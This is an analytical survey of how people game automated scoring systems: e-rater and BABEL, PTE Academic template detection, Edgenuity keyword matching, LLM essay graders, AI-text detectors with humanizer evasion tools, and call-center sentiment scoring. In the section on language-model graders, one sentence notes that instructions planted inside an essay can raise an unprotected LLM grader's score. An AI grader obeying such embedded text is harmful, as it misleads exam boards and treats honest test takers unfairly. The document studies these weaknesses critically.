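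In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) called the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because no student could run BABEL in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues had conceded that students were unlikely to produce such text, and that essays with a little nonsense mixed in would be harder to catch. ETS treated BABEL as one gaming strategy to block, and expected to find and block others. Perelman argued that BABEL's success showed that the engine does not measure writing, and that coaches could teach milder versions of the same tricks, such as padding and memorized lists of long words.

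Cahill and colleagues cite an earlier ETS experiment that tested a milder version, in which a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but he doesn't test replacing more words in students' essays either. The detector's results show that test takers do not write like BABEL, but not how many have learned to pad their essays.

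Coaching of this sort also happens when humans do the grading. Perelman mentions a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, described in 1983, that used the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers noticed the pattern, but Perelman claims that e-rater would have rewarded it.

### GRE essays from mainland China

The most discussed evidence about real test takers is a gap between machine and human scores for essays from mainland China. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012), Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found that e-rater gave these GRE issue essays an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. The gap is 0.45 points on the six-point scale, or about 0.60 standard deviations, though Perelman describes it as over half a point. For most other countries the difference was trivial. A later ETS analysis of 4,005 Chinese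 essays from 2009 and 2010 found much the same gap.

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that the gap came from coaching schools that have students memorize long stretches of generic, correct English. They had two reasons, neither based on counting the memorized text in the essays. The gap was much smaller for test takers from Taiwan, who share a language with those from mainland China, which suggests that language was not the cause. It was also smaller on the argument task, where test takers must criticize a particular piece of reasoning and generic text is presumably harder to use.

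The later analysis pointed to the engine's weights. Compared with test takers in general, those from China wrote longer essays, with higher scores for organization and vocabulary but more language errors. After reviewing the essays on which e-rater and humans disagreed most, expert raters suggested that e-rater overvalued length, was too lenient about errors and sometimes gave too little credit for content. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, add that the human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while the engine adds up weighted features. For example, a human might refuse to give more than a 3 to an essay whose errors make it hard to follow, however long and well organized it is, but a weighted sum can't apply that kind of limit.

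This mismatch would produce a gap even if everyone wrote in good faith, but its effect is hard to separate from that of coaching, because memorized passages also make essays longer and tidier. Ramineni and Williamson's raters found a lot of memorized "shell text" in the Chinese essays, according to passages quoted in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources. However, they found it particularly in argument essays, which had the smaller gap, and this counts somewhat against the coaching theory. ETS trains human raters to treat such text neutrally, but e-rater was not trained to do so and "may be overscoring" it.

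Perelman suggests a different cause. The engine misses about half of all errors with articles ("a" and "the"), which Mandarin speakers often find difficult. That may contribute, but it should have helped test takers from Taiwan as well. Gaps between e-rater and human scores also appear where nobody suspects coaching. On the argument task, African American test takers averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. I think coaching probably explains part of the Chinese gap, but how much is unknown.

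The gap did not directly affect GRE results. By 2014, ETS was using e-rater on the GRE only as a check. It called in a second human scorer when e-rater and the first human disagreed, and it averaged only the human scores. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, had experts rescore GRE essays chosen by a shell-text detector and found no sign that such text had affected the official scores. However, Perelman quotes an ETS web page from 2020 that describes averaging the human and e-rater scores, so the policy may have changed by then.

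The TOEFL did average the human and e-rater scores, according to TOEFL Resources, which is written by a TOEFL teacher. It reports a smaller gap for Chinese test takers on that test (d = 0.25). It also describes teachers coaching students for e-rater by having them learn a few all-purpose sentences with a blank for the topic, each followed by a memorized generality about health or careers, so that 15% or 20% of the essay is in perfect English. ETS had also licensed e-rater to a Chinese test-preparation site, where students could practice on the engine itself. This is one teacher's account, but it shows that coaching aimed at e-rater exists.

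### Keywords on Edgenuity

Monica Chin reported a much simpler case in The Verge in September 2020, when many American pupils were studying at home. A 12-year-old scored 50 out of 100 on a history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, noticed that the mark had appeared at once and guessed that software was grading by matching keywords. After that, her son wrote two full sentences, added a list of every word that might be relevant, and got full marks. Simmons said he had gone from an F to an A+ without learning anything.

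According to the company's help pages, answers to some questions got 100% if they contained at least one keyword and 0% if they contained none. This was a fixed rule rather than a trained model, so a list of keywords got full marks. The evidence is a news report about a few pupils, but the published rule makes the report easy to believe. The case also weakens the old defense that only experts can fool a grader, since a parent and a child did it within days.

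### Texas

The Texas state test, STAAR, has higher stakes, partly because the state uses the results to rate schools. An automated engine has scored most of its written answers since the 2023–24 school year. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that the state had trained the engine on about 3,000 human-scored answers, and that people would rescore about a quarter of all answers, including those the engine marked as low-confidence.

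The first complaints were about scores of zero. In the fall of 2023, when the engine was new, about eight in ten written answers on the English II exam got no points, according to The Dallas Morning News. The previous spring, when only humans scored the exam, about a quarter got none. State officials attributed the rise to the many people who retake the exam in the fall after failing it. That must explain some of the rise, but nobody can tell how much without human scores for the same answers.

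Dallas's school district has asked for human rescoring of answers it thought were scored too low, and in 2025 over a third of the challenged scores went up. Because the district chose which answers to challenge, this rate doesn't show how often the engine scores answers too low overall. Human marks often change on appeal too. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that in Estonia, where two people mark each upper-secondary leaving essay, 51% of 69 appeals raised the mark in 2023, as did 60% of 96 appeals in 2024. A better check on the Texas engine would be to have people rescore a random sample of answers without seeing the original marks.

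As of 2026 the engine is still in use, though a law passed in 2025 will replace STAAR with three shorter tests a year from 2027–28. Critics worry that schools will train pupils to write for the machine. School ratings give schools a motive to do this, but so far the practice has not been documented. The zeros and the rescoring concern the engine's accuracy and don't show whether anyone has learned to exploit it.

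### What language-model graders change

AI writing tools have worsened the weaknesses of the older engines. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that e-rater gave AI-written essays on GRE tasks higher scores than trained human raters did. E-rater's weights depend on polished prose going with good reasoning, as it usually does among human writers, but AI-written essays can be polished without being well reasoned. Hao, a research director at ETS, considers this mainly a problem for unsupervised writing, since a supervised exam can keep the tools out.

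A language model given a rubric can at least respond to what an essay argues. The Estonian study used this approach to score 1,545 essays from trial exams in 2024, with models from OpenAI and Google that have since been superseded. The researchers gave the models no sample essays and requested a score for each of nine criteria separately, so that one score would not affect another. On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o's totals differed from the average of two human raters by 2.66 points out of 27. About two thirds of its totals fell within the range set by the humans' marks.

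GPT-4.1 matched the human raters less closely on the twelfth-grade essays. It scored them 4.68 points higher on average, and only 36% of its totals fell within the human range. A prompt telling it to be stricter reduced the excess only to 4.27 points. An exam board could subtract a consistent excess, but the model's excess on the ninth-grade essays was only 1.71 points, so the board would have to measure the correction separately for each exam.

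For the five criteria that concern language, the researchers also built an older kind of grader, which scores essays from counts of features such as spelling corrections and rare words. It did as well as the language models or better, most clearly on punctuation, spelling and formatting. The comparison slightly favors the older grader, because it learned from human marks and could give fractions of a point. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of language models is in scoring content, for which counted features are of little use.

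That advantage would presumably stop BABEL, which no student could use anyway. It may not stop padding and polish, because surface features closely tracked the marks that newer language models gave in the study by Corsi and colleagues. The kind of coaching that Perelman described could therefore still work. The Estonian trial can't show whether it would, because the pupils had little reason to try to game the grader, and a few turned in a poem or only a title. Instructions placed inside an essay can also raise the score that an unprotected language model gives it, a weakness that e-rater's weighted sum doesn't have.

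## The Pearson Test of English: memorized templates against a scoring engine

Memorized templates, unlike BABEL essays, turn up in real exams. Test takers recite them on the Pearson Test of English (PTE) Academic, a computer-based test that the education company Pearson launched in 2009. Pearson has described in unusual detail how it has tried to stop this. Most of the evidence comes from Pearson, which sells the test and has an interest in showing that people can trust the scores.

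### What a high score is worth

People take PTE Academic to enter universities or get visas. More than 3,500 institutions accept it, according to Pearson (2025), and it can be used for British, Australian and New Zealand visas. About half of test takers take it to migrate (Hughes and Clesham, 2025, *Establishing score concordance between the enhanced PTE Academic and IELTS Academic*). In 2024, about 60% of test takers came from India, China and Nepal.

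Scores run from 10 to 90. Undergraduate courses typically ask for a minimum between 51 and 60, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, but migrants to Australia often have reason to aim much higher. Some Australian visas depend on points, and "Proficient" English adds 10 while "Superior" adds 20, according to Cialfo's *PTE Score for Australia PR*, a page by a company that sells discounted test bookings. Until August 2025, Superior English meant 79 in each of the four skills. IDP IELTS's *PTE changes*, a page promoting a rival test, cites a test taker who told the Australian broadcaster SBS that students had to sit the test six to ten times to reach that score.

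The Australian thresholds now differ by skill. Applicants need 69 for listening, 70 for reading, 85 for writing and 88 for speaking, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Superior English*. Hughes and Clesham match these scores to band 8 on IELTS, the rival test. The required scores are highest in writing and speaking, the two skills where memorized text can help.

### How a template earns marks

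PTE Academic draws its essay questions from a large pool, so nobody can memorize an answer to each one. Test takers can instead memorize a template, a fixed text with gaps that they fill with words from the question. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) gives an example that begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology TOPIC have become an integral part". A singular topic makes this memorized sentence ungrammatical ("tourism have become").

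*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Pearson team, includes a longer template. The template has about 225 words, not counting whatever the test taker writes in its four gaps. Essays of 200 to 300 words get full marks for length, so the template is already long enough with the gaps empty. It also supplies rare words ("preponderant"), linking words ("hence", "besides") and a variety of sentence structures.

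Pearson's *How to prepare for the PTE essay writing task* describes the older marking scheme, in which content was worth 3 of 15 points. The other 12 were for length, structure, grammar, range of language, vocabulary and spelling, and a memorized text can help with all of these. An essay that scored zero for content got no points at all, but one content point made it eligible for the other 12.

Pearson's essay engine learned from human ratings and scores content with latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning from how words occur across large collections of writing. From the start, the engine gave zero to essays that were plainly off topic. Hughes and Clesham concede that newer templates, read in isolation, could look relevant to both human raters and the engine. Samant and colleagues add that raters often give the test taker the benefit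 of the doubt when they first see a template, and recognize it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. An engine trained on these raters' marks will probably be lenient toward new templates too.

Templates for the speaking tasks are cruder. In Describe Image, test takers look at a picture or chart for 25 seconds and then talk about it for 40. In one template, the speaker says "I can see" followed by a color, several times, and then does the same with numbers. Some people choose the colors and numbers before the exam, whether or not they appear in the image. Hughes and Clesham note that such answers don't score especially well.

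Stock phrases may work less well on graders that use large language models. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, added one formulaic sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental to 545 answers on another company's test. The average score rose only from 3.11 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. But that test measures skills such as teamwork and is designed to ignore writing quality, whereas an English test has to reward the good vocabulary and structure that a template supplies.

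### Speaking like a robot

Some test takers follow advice that may not help them. Hughes and Clesham report that some put on a British accent, talk unnaturally fast or speak robotically because coaches have told them the scoring system gives higher scores to certain ways of speaking. Others fill every second of the answer time with repeated phrases. In Repeat Sentence, where the task is to repeat a sentence exactly, some people say only part of it because they think a full answer gives them more chances to make mistakes.

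Pearson's published criteria contradict much of this. Staccato speech gets low marks on the fluency scale, and a partial answer to Repeat Sentence can't get full marks for content. Hughes and Clesham call these behaviors gaming even when they don't raise the score, because they hide how well the person speaks. Such behaviors may be worse for the test taker than gaming that works, since the person practices bad English without getting a higher score.

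People outside Pearson can't see how the engine scores answers, so new theories keep appearing. GradRight, a company that advises students, warns in *PTE exam pattern* that the AI now detects the "rhythmic monotony" of a recited template. Pearson's account of its speaking detector mentions similarity to known templates, original content and coherence, but not rhythm. A nervous speaker who believes the warning might vary their rhythm needlessly.

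### Pearson's gaming score

In 2022, after more than five years of research, Pearson added automatic template detectors for the essay and two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture. Each response received a gaming score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that a human rater would be more likely to flag it as templated. If the score passed a threshold, the system gave the response zero without human review. Pearson set the threshold high to avoid punishing honest test takers, and it did not count ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion" as templates.

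Pearson checked the essay detector on 2,000 randomly selected essays. Two people rated each essay without seeing the gaming score, and they agreed on 1,530. Among those, the detector flagged 16 that both raters had considered acceptable, which Pearson reports as a false positive rate of 1.04%. In a similar check of 1,000 spoken responses, the raters agreed on 823, and the detector flagged none that both had considered acceptable.

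The essay figure makes the detector look a little safer than the check supports. It is 16 out of all 1,530 essays, including those that both raters flagged, so the rate among honest essays must be higher. It also leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where a mistake is most likely.

Pearson then reviewed the 16 essays again, found large amounts of template text in every one, and concluded that the detector had been right each time. That may be true, since raters often don't recognize a template. But Pearson's own standard for human raters requires both that much of the text be memorized and that the rest fail to address the question properly, and finding template text establishes only the first.

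### Human raters and new tasks

In 2024, Pearson added human raters to the routine scoring of two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture. A rater now scores the content of every response alongside the engine, and a second, senior rater settles any disagreement. The first rater also sees a label from the detector, such as "Some evidence of gaming". The label can help the rater recognize an unfamiliar template, but it also makes the rater's judgment less independent of the machine. Pearson planned to train the detector further on the raters' decisions, so the raters and the detector could come to agree more often partly because each influenced the other.

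In a trial with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human raters correlated at .95. Pearson concludes that people who don't rely on templates will see no change. But even with a correlation that high, a few people's scores could drop a lot, and the raters in the trial didn't have the detector's labels.

Pearson made wider changes on August 7, 2025. It added two speaking tasks, Summarize Group Discussion and Respond to a Situation, the second of which asks what the test taker would say in particular circumstances. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, people now check content on seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. Only the engine scores pronunciation and fluency, and Pearson says this protects against human bias about accents. Results still usually arrive within two days.

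The marking scheme for the essay changed as well:

| Essay trait | Older maximum | Maximum since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 3 | 6 |
| Development, structure and coherence | 2 | 6 |
| General linguistic range | 2 | 6 |
| Form (mainly length) | 2 | 2 |
| Grammar | 2 | 2 |
| Vocabulary | 2 | 2 |
| Spelling | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 26 |

If every point counts the same, content's share of the marks has risen only from 20% to 23%. The larger change is that human experts now review the top three traits in the table, which make up 69% of the points. The new content scale also gives only 1 or 2 points out of 6 to essays made up largely of generic statements, so a templated essay that avoids a zero should still lose marks.

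### How the essay detector finds a template

Samant and colleagues describe how a detector of this kind works on essays. The software cuts known templates into shorter pieces, because test takers mix parts from different ones. It then moves a window of a few words along the essay and compares each stretch with the template pieces and the question. It measures edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one string into another, so it can still find a match when a test taker replaces or misspells a word. The software uses the matches to calculate the number and percentage of words in three groups: those that don't come from a template, those that don't come from the question, and those that come from neither. A trained classifier uses these six features to make a decision.

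With the team's design, Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining anything. The team could instead have trained a model directly on the wording of templated essays, but such a model tends to learn the particular templates in its training data.

Experts had labeled 319 essays as showing little or no, some, or significant use of templates, and the detector was meant to find the last group. The researchers trained it on 213 essays and tested it on the other 106, of which the experts had put 55 in the significant group. The detector flagged 32 essays, all from that group. Its precision, the share of flagged essays that belonged to the group, was 100%, and its recall, the share of the group it flagged, was 58%. With only 32 flagged essays, the true precision could be as low as about 91%. The missed essays included some with templates that were not on the list and some that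 the human had judged by a stricter standard than the detector used.

The original labels were lost because of Pearson's data retention policies, so the team couldn't report how well the experts agreed on these essays. In a separate exercise, two raters judged whether 4,000 responses were templated and agreed on 77% of them. Each flagged about 71% of the responses, so they would have agreed on about 59% by chance. The 71% doesn't show how common templates are, because the paper doesn't explain how the team chose the responses. No detector can match every rater when people disagree this often about what counts as a templated essay.

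### Detection jumps, then decays

After Pearson released the first version of the detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. The team suspected that test takers had switched to new templates, and found evidence for this in recent responses and on social media, where influencers were announcing that the "algorithm had changed" and "PTE banned templates". Pearson added the new templates to its list and developed software to find others automatically. Over the following months, the share flagged jumped with each new release, then fell as the recommended templates changed again.

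This is adaptive drift in a working exam, and the jumps matter as much as the decay. Suppose 20% of test takers use templates and the detector catches 60% of them, so it flags 12% of essays. That share falls to 6% if half of the template users switch to templates that are not on the list, or if half write their own essays instead. But if they write their own, an updated list would find nothing new, and Pearson's updates kept finding more. A lower threshold could also produce a jump, although Samant and colleagues report checking samples of flagged essays by hand before setting a threshold. At least part of the decline therefore probably came from test takers switching templates.

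It is impossible to judge how large a part, because Pearson removed the percentages and dates from its published chart. Detection might have fallen by 10% or by 90% between releases, over weeks or months. Pearson could resolve much of this uncertainty by regularly having people rate a random sample of all essays, as it did once for the 2022 detector, and publishing the results.

### Better English or better templates?

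Samant and colleagues also report an encouraging trend of online coaching videos telling test takers that a template alone won't get a high score. For full credit, test takers must write about the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add. Pearson gives no count of these videos. Other coaches have changed their advice less. E2Language's *PTE Academic* warns that generic templated framing may count as unoriginal, yet offers "sample sentence patterns" on the same page. EduBenchmark's undated *PTE Essay Writing Scoring & Structure* still promotes a "PTE 90 score essay template".

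The new advice probably leads to some improvement. Writing a relevant and correct clause takes more English than copying a noun from the question, and people may learn something by practicing it. But the advice also helps test takers get past the detector, since four of the detector's six features fall when they copy more of the template and rise when they fill the gaps with more original words. The memorized part can still supply the structure and the impressive vocabulary. TOEFL Resources argues that templates work best for intermediate students who want to pass as advanced, because they can fill the gaps with decent clauses. The advice may only teach these students to use a template well.

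Comparing PTE scores with other measures of English could help to settle whether catching templates made the scores more accurate. The available comparison is from late 2024, when 1,522 people took both PTE Academic and IELTS. Their overall scores correlated at .78, their speaking scores at .60 and their writing scores at .56. The writing correlation is low partly because most people's IELTS writing scores fall within a narrow range. Without comparable results from before 2022, these correlations can't show whether accuracy improved.

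The detector may also miss the test takers who spend the most. TOEFL Resources describes expensive tutors in South Korea, one nicknamed "The Writing Sniper", who write personal templates for TOEFL students and spend weeks teaching the students to use them. These templates never reach the public web, whereas Hughes and Clesham reported in 2024 that every essay template on Pearson's list could be traced to a preparation website or forum. Pearson also compares test takers' responses with one another, which could expose a template that a tutor sells to many clients, but not one that only one person uses. The human raters who have read every essay since August 2025 might notice that a private template sounds generic, although they would be seeing it for the first time. Someone who copies a free template from social media is much more likely to get a zero than someone who uses a private one.

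## Students and detectors of AI-written text

Pearson's template detector compares an essay with a list of known templates. A detector of AI-written text estimates how closely a text resembles the output of language models, because a chatbot writes new sentences for each user and there is no list to compare against. It uses style as a proxy for whether the student wrote the work. Students who cheat can change their style to get past the detector, and so can honest students who fear being wrongly flagged.

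### From a score to an accusation

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. It describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity, which measures how surprising the word choices are, and burstiness, which measures how much that surprise varies over the text. Language models favor likely words, so a steady run of them suggests that AI wrote the text. Pangram and Originality.ai are instead classifiers trained to tell human writing from AI writing.

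A detector's result is often a percentage, which is easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated". That could be the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. If a chatbot is known to have written one paragraph out of ten, the figure would be 100% under the second reading and 10% under the third. Plagiarism software is easier to check because, as the University of Kentucky notes, it can show the matching document. An accused student can't inspect the evidence behind a detector's percentage in the same way.

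A detector flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-written work but also flags more work that students wrote themselves. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors under that limit. Teachers still have to decide how to respond to a flag, and some treat it as proof of AI use.

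### False flags at one university

In the fall of 2024, Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin's AI detector. Turnitin claims a false positive rate of 1% to 2%, according to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the university's vice provost. Davis calculates that even at 1%, the detector probably flagged almost 1,485 pieces wrongly. That estimate is slightly too high because it applies the rate to all the work, and only human-written work can produce a false positive. The table corrects for this and assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI-written work.

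| Share of work written by AI | AI-written work flagged | Honest work flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,337 | 1,471 | 52% |
| 10% | 13,369 | 1,337 | 9% |
| 30% | 40,108 | 1,040 | 3% |

The number of honest students flagged changes little from row to row, but the chance that a flagged student used AI differs greatly. Mount Royal University in Canada makes the same point in an advisory to its staff, and adds that a university cannot tell how many of its students use AI.

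The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. A student who hands in 40 honest papers, each with an independent 1% chance of being flagged, has a 33% chance of at least one flag. The errors probably cluster on students with certain writing styles, so fewer than 33% of students would get a false flag, but some would get several.

### How accurate detectors are now

Epoch AI tested the detectors on 495 human passages, all published before ChatGPT's release, and on passages by three recent language models. Some of the AI passages came from a simple request, and others from a request to imitate a particular author.

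| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

These are good results, but zero errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true error rate of about 0.6%. At Washington State, with 10% of work written by AI, that rate would produce about 800 false flags a term. The human-written passages also came from well-known authors and scientists, who may not write like students.

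*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) has better evidence on ordinary writers. It covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy, about half of them from before ChatGPT. Each applicant wrote at least five essays. In the years before ChatGPT, GPTZero at its strictest setting falsely flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Both detectors can also label a text "mixed", meaning partly AI-written. Counting that label as a flag raised Pangram's false positive rate to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. A university that bans all AI help might want to act on "mixed" labels, but it would then accuse many more honest people.

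By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants, although the program forbids using AI. If the 0.8% false-positive rate still held, fewer than 2% of the flagged applicants had not used AI. This matches the bottom row of the table above, where cheating is common and most flags are right.

Detectors are much less useful for deciding how a student used AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested GPTZero and Pangram on summaries of published research papers. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 summaries from 2013 to 2015. After an LLM had reworked the prose of these and more recent summaries, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Karr and colleagues treat the reworking as a stand-in for permitted editing, and conclude that detectors punish honest students. But their prompt asked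 the LLM to rewrite the text, not just correct its grammar, and many teachers would object to a student doing that. The experiment does show that a teacher can't tell from a high score whether a student had AI polish an argument or supply it.

None of these three studies tested Turnitin, so they can't show whether Washington State's detector was equally accurate.

### Writers whose first language is not English

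The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. This is probably because learners of English use common, predictable words, which those detectors treated as a sign of AI.

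People still quote the figure as if it described current products. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) opens with it, and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites it as evidence that detectors have failed. But in later tests of commercial detectors, Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors falsely flagged essays more often when the writers were international applicants or had taken English tests. *AI Detection and Accountability*, a chapter in an online textbook, reports that newer peer-reviewed research, particularly on Turnitin, has not reproduced the bias for entirely human text.

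Some of the detectors that researchers have released publicly are still very poor. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so a teacher who picks a free detector could end up with one that flags everybody. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study has no native speakers for comparison, so it doesn't measure bias against non-native speakers, and one of the researchers works for the editing company.

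International students may still face more accusations than domestic students even if a detector is accurate, because more of them use AI. In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. A ban on AI help with language therefore affects international students more.

### Students who hide their use of AI

Students can buy tools to hide their use of AI. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes two kinds that companies and influencers promote to students on TikTok and YouTube. "Humanizers" rewrite AI text so that it sounds less like AI. "Autotypers" feed text into a document gradually so that its editing history looks like a person's work. Autotypers appeared because many teachers had started to check editing histories.

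Rewriting tools can be very effective at hiding AI-written text from detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written summaries through a commercial rewriting tool, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. The researchers didn't check whether the rewritten summaries still made sense, and a student who lowers a detector score this way might also get a worse grade.

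Detector makers have responded with updates, much as Pearson did with templates. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) lists Turnitin's steps: a detector in 2023, detection of AI paraphrasing in July 2024, a controlled writing environment in May 2025, and detection of humanized text in August 2025. It is unclear how well Turnitin detects humanized text, since Karr and colleagues tested other companies' detectors.

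Some companies sell to both professors and students. Grammarly offers professors a tool that analyzes a document's history, and offers students tools that generate text, make it sound more human and find phrases that a detector might flag. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's parent company, told the Times that the race between detection and evasion was "ultimately, a dead end".

No one knows how many students use these tools. About 9% of students admitted to outright cheating in one large study that the Times cites, but students who hide their AI use may not admit it in a survey.

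### Students who wrote the work themselves

Honest students have started to check and change their own writing. Miles Pulvers, a student at Northeastern University, never uses AI to write essays but runs every one through a detector before handing it in, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by To Vima. Pulvers finds that detectors sometimes flag these essays. In *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, Jacobs describes a pupil whose school laptop came with an AI checker. The checker scored the pupil's essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story as "18% AI-written", apparently because of the word "devoid", and the pupil replaced the word. Jacobs adds that some strong writers are toning down their style.

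Some students turn to AI to protect themselves from detectors. Maye (2026), in *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI*, describes a student who had never used generative AI until she heard a rumor that em dashes set off detectors. She then began running her writing through AI tools to see how it would register. Students also keep evidence of their work. The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that some schools require drafts or version histories from students who would otherwise fail because of a detector's score.

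These are individual cases, some of which reached the press because they were striking, so they can't show how common the habits are. The fear behind them seems widespread. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit communities, students mentioned detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% versus 20.4%), and many worried about false flags that hadn't happened yet. However, people with a grievance are more likely to post.

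The one experiment on whether warning people about an AI detector changes how they write is too small to settle much. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. The two groups' texts were indistinguishable on every feature Tabach measured, and most of the text in both groups came straight from the chatbot. But all the participants used AI and faced no consequences if the detector caught them, so we can infer little from the result about honest students who could fail a course if they were flagged.

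When an honest student replaces "devoid", the change is gaming in the sense used for other graders, because it improves the score without changing who wrote the essay. Unusually, though, the student is trying to correct a wrong result. The change also makes the writing plainer for no reason a reader would care about. Most of this effort is probably wasted with the better commercial detectors, because they rarely flag human text. Having a chatbot smooth an honest essay to make it safer may even create the evidence for an accusation. In the experiment by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the older summaries at first, but 64% of them after an LLM had reworked them.

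### Why universities drop detectors or keep them

Washington State cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026. Davis cites false positives, students' distress, and the fact that instructors see the score but students don't, so students can't raise a problem in advance. Davis also reports that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of hearing-board cases about AI ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. This shows that instructors kept bringing cases on evidence that was insufficient under the university's own rules, not that a third of the accused were innocent.

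Other universities give similar reasons. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites cost, bias and unreliability, and says that in internal tests the detector more than once rated human text as 100% AI. It also claims that no product can identify AI text effectively. The commercial tests contradict this, at least for undisguised text. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes statements from Yale, where Turnitin's AI detection is switched off, and from Vanderbilt, which disabled it in 2023. In South Africa, the University of the Free State is ending its use of all AI detection software, according to Nova News.

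Some institutions have kept their AI detectors. The Broward school district in Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, told NPR that it knows Turnitin's tool makes mistakes and that it uses the tool to start conversations, not to grade (Michigan Public, 2025). The district also values the time the tool saves teachers. The University of Bristol was still offering Turnitin's detector in September 2025. Sharkey (2026) writes in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* that colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to their course software.

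In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, faculty at Washington State make a good case for keeping the detector. They point out that the rules already forbade using a score as the only evidence. Some instructors had used a flag as a reason to look closer, for example by comparing the paper with the student's earlier work. Such checks matter most in online courses with a lot of writing, where a supervised in-person exam may not be possible.

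Removing the software also doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would rate the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero had classed as human about a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written. The program used no detection software in its admissions decisions, yet applicants with AI-written essays got in less often than similar applicants without them. The officers in the experiment also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written. An honest applicant whose prose sounds like a chatbot's could therefore lose a place without ever being accused.

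## Call-center workers scored on sentiment

Call-center workers can lose pay because of the words they and their callers use on the phone. Many employers run recorded calls through sentiment analysis, software that rates how positive or negative a conversation was. They use positive language as a proxy for good service. Workers and their unions have described these scores in some detail, but there is very little research on what workers do to raise them.

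### From a recording to a bonus

*Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), a study for the Austrian research group Cracked Labs, explains how the software works. Christl read several thousand pages of documentation, mostly from Genesys, an American company whose customers use its cloud software to manage about 720,000 workers.

The software first transcribes the call. Some regional dialects cause transcription errors, which carry over into the later steps. Next, the software searches the transcript for words and phrases on a list, each worth a number of points. "Perfect" and "great" might add points, while "unacceptable" and "ridiculous" take them away. The software totals the agent's and caller's points separately, then adds the two totals. In one sample report, the agent got +27 and the caller −30, so the call got −3.

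A similar search checks whether the agent followed the script. It can detect a missing greeting or a forbidden phrase such as "calm down". The software can also mark silences and interruptions, and some vendors' products analyze tone of voice.

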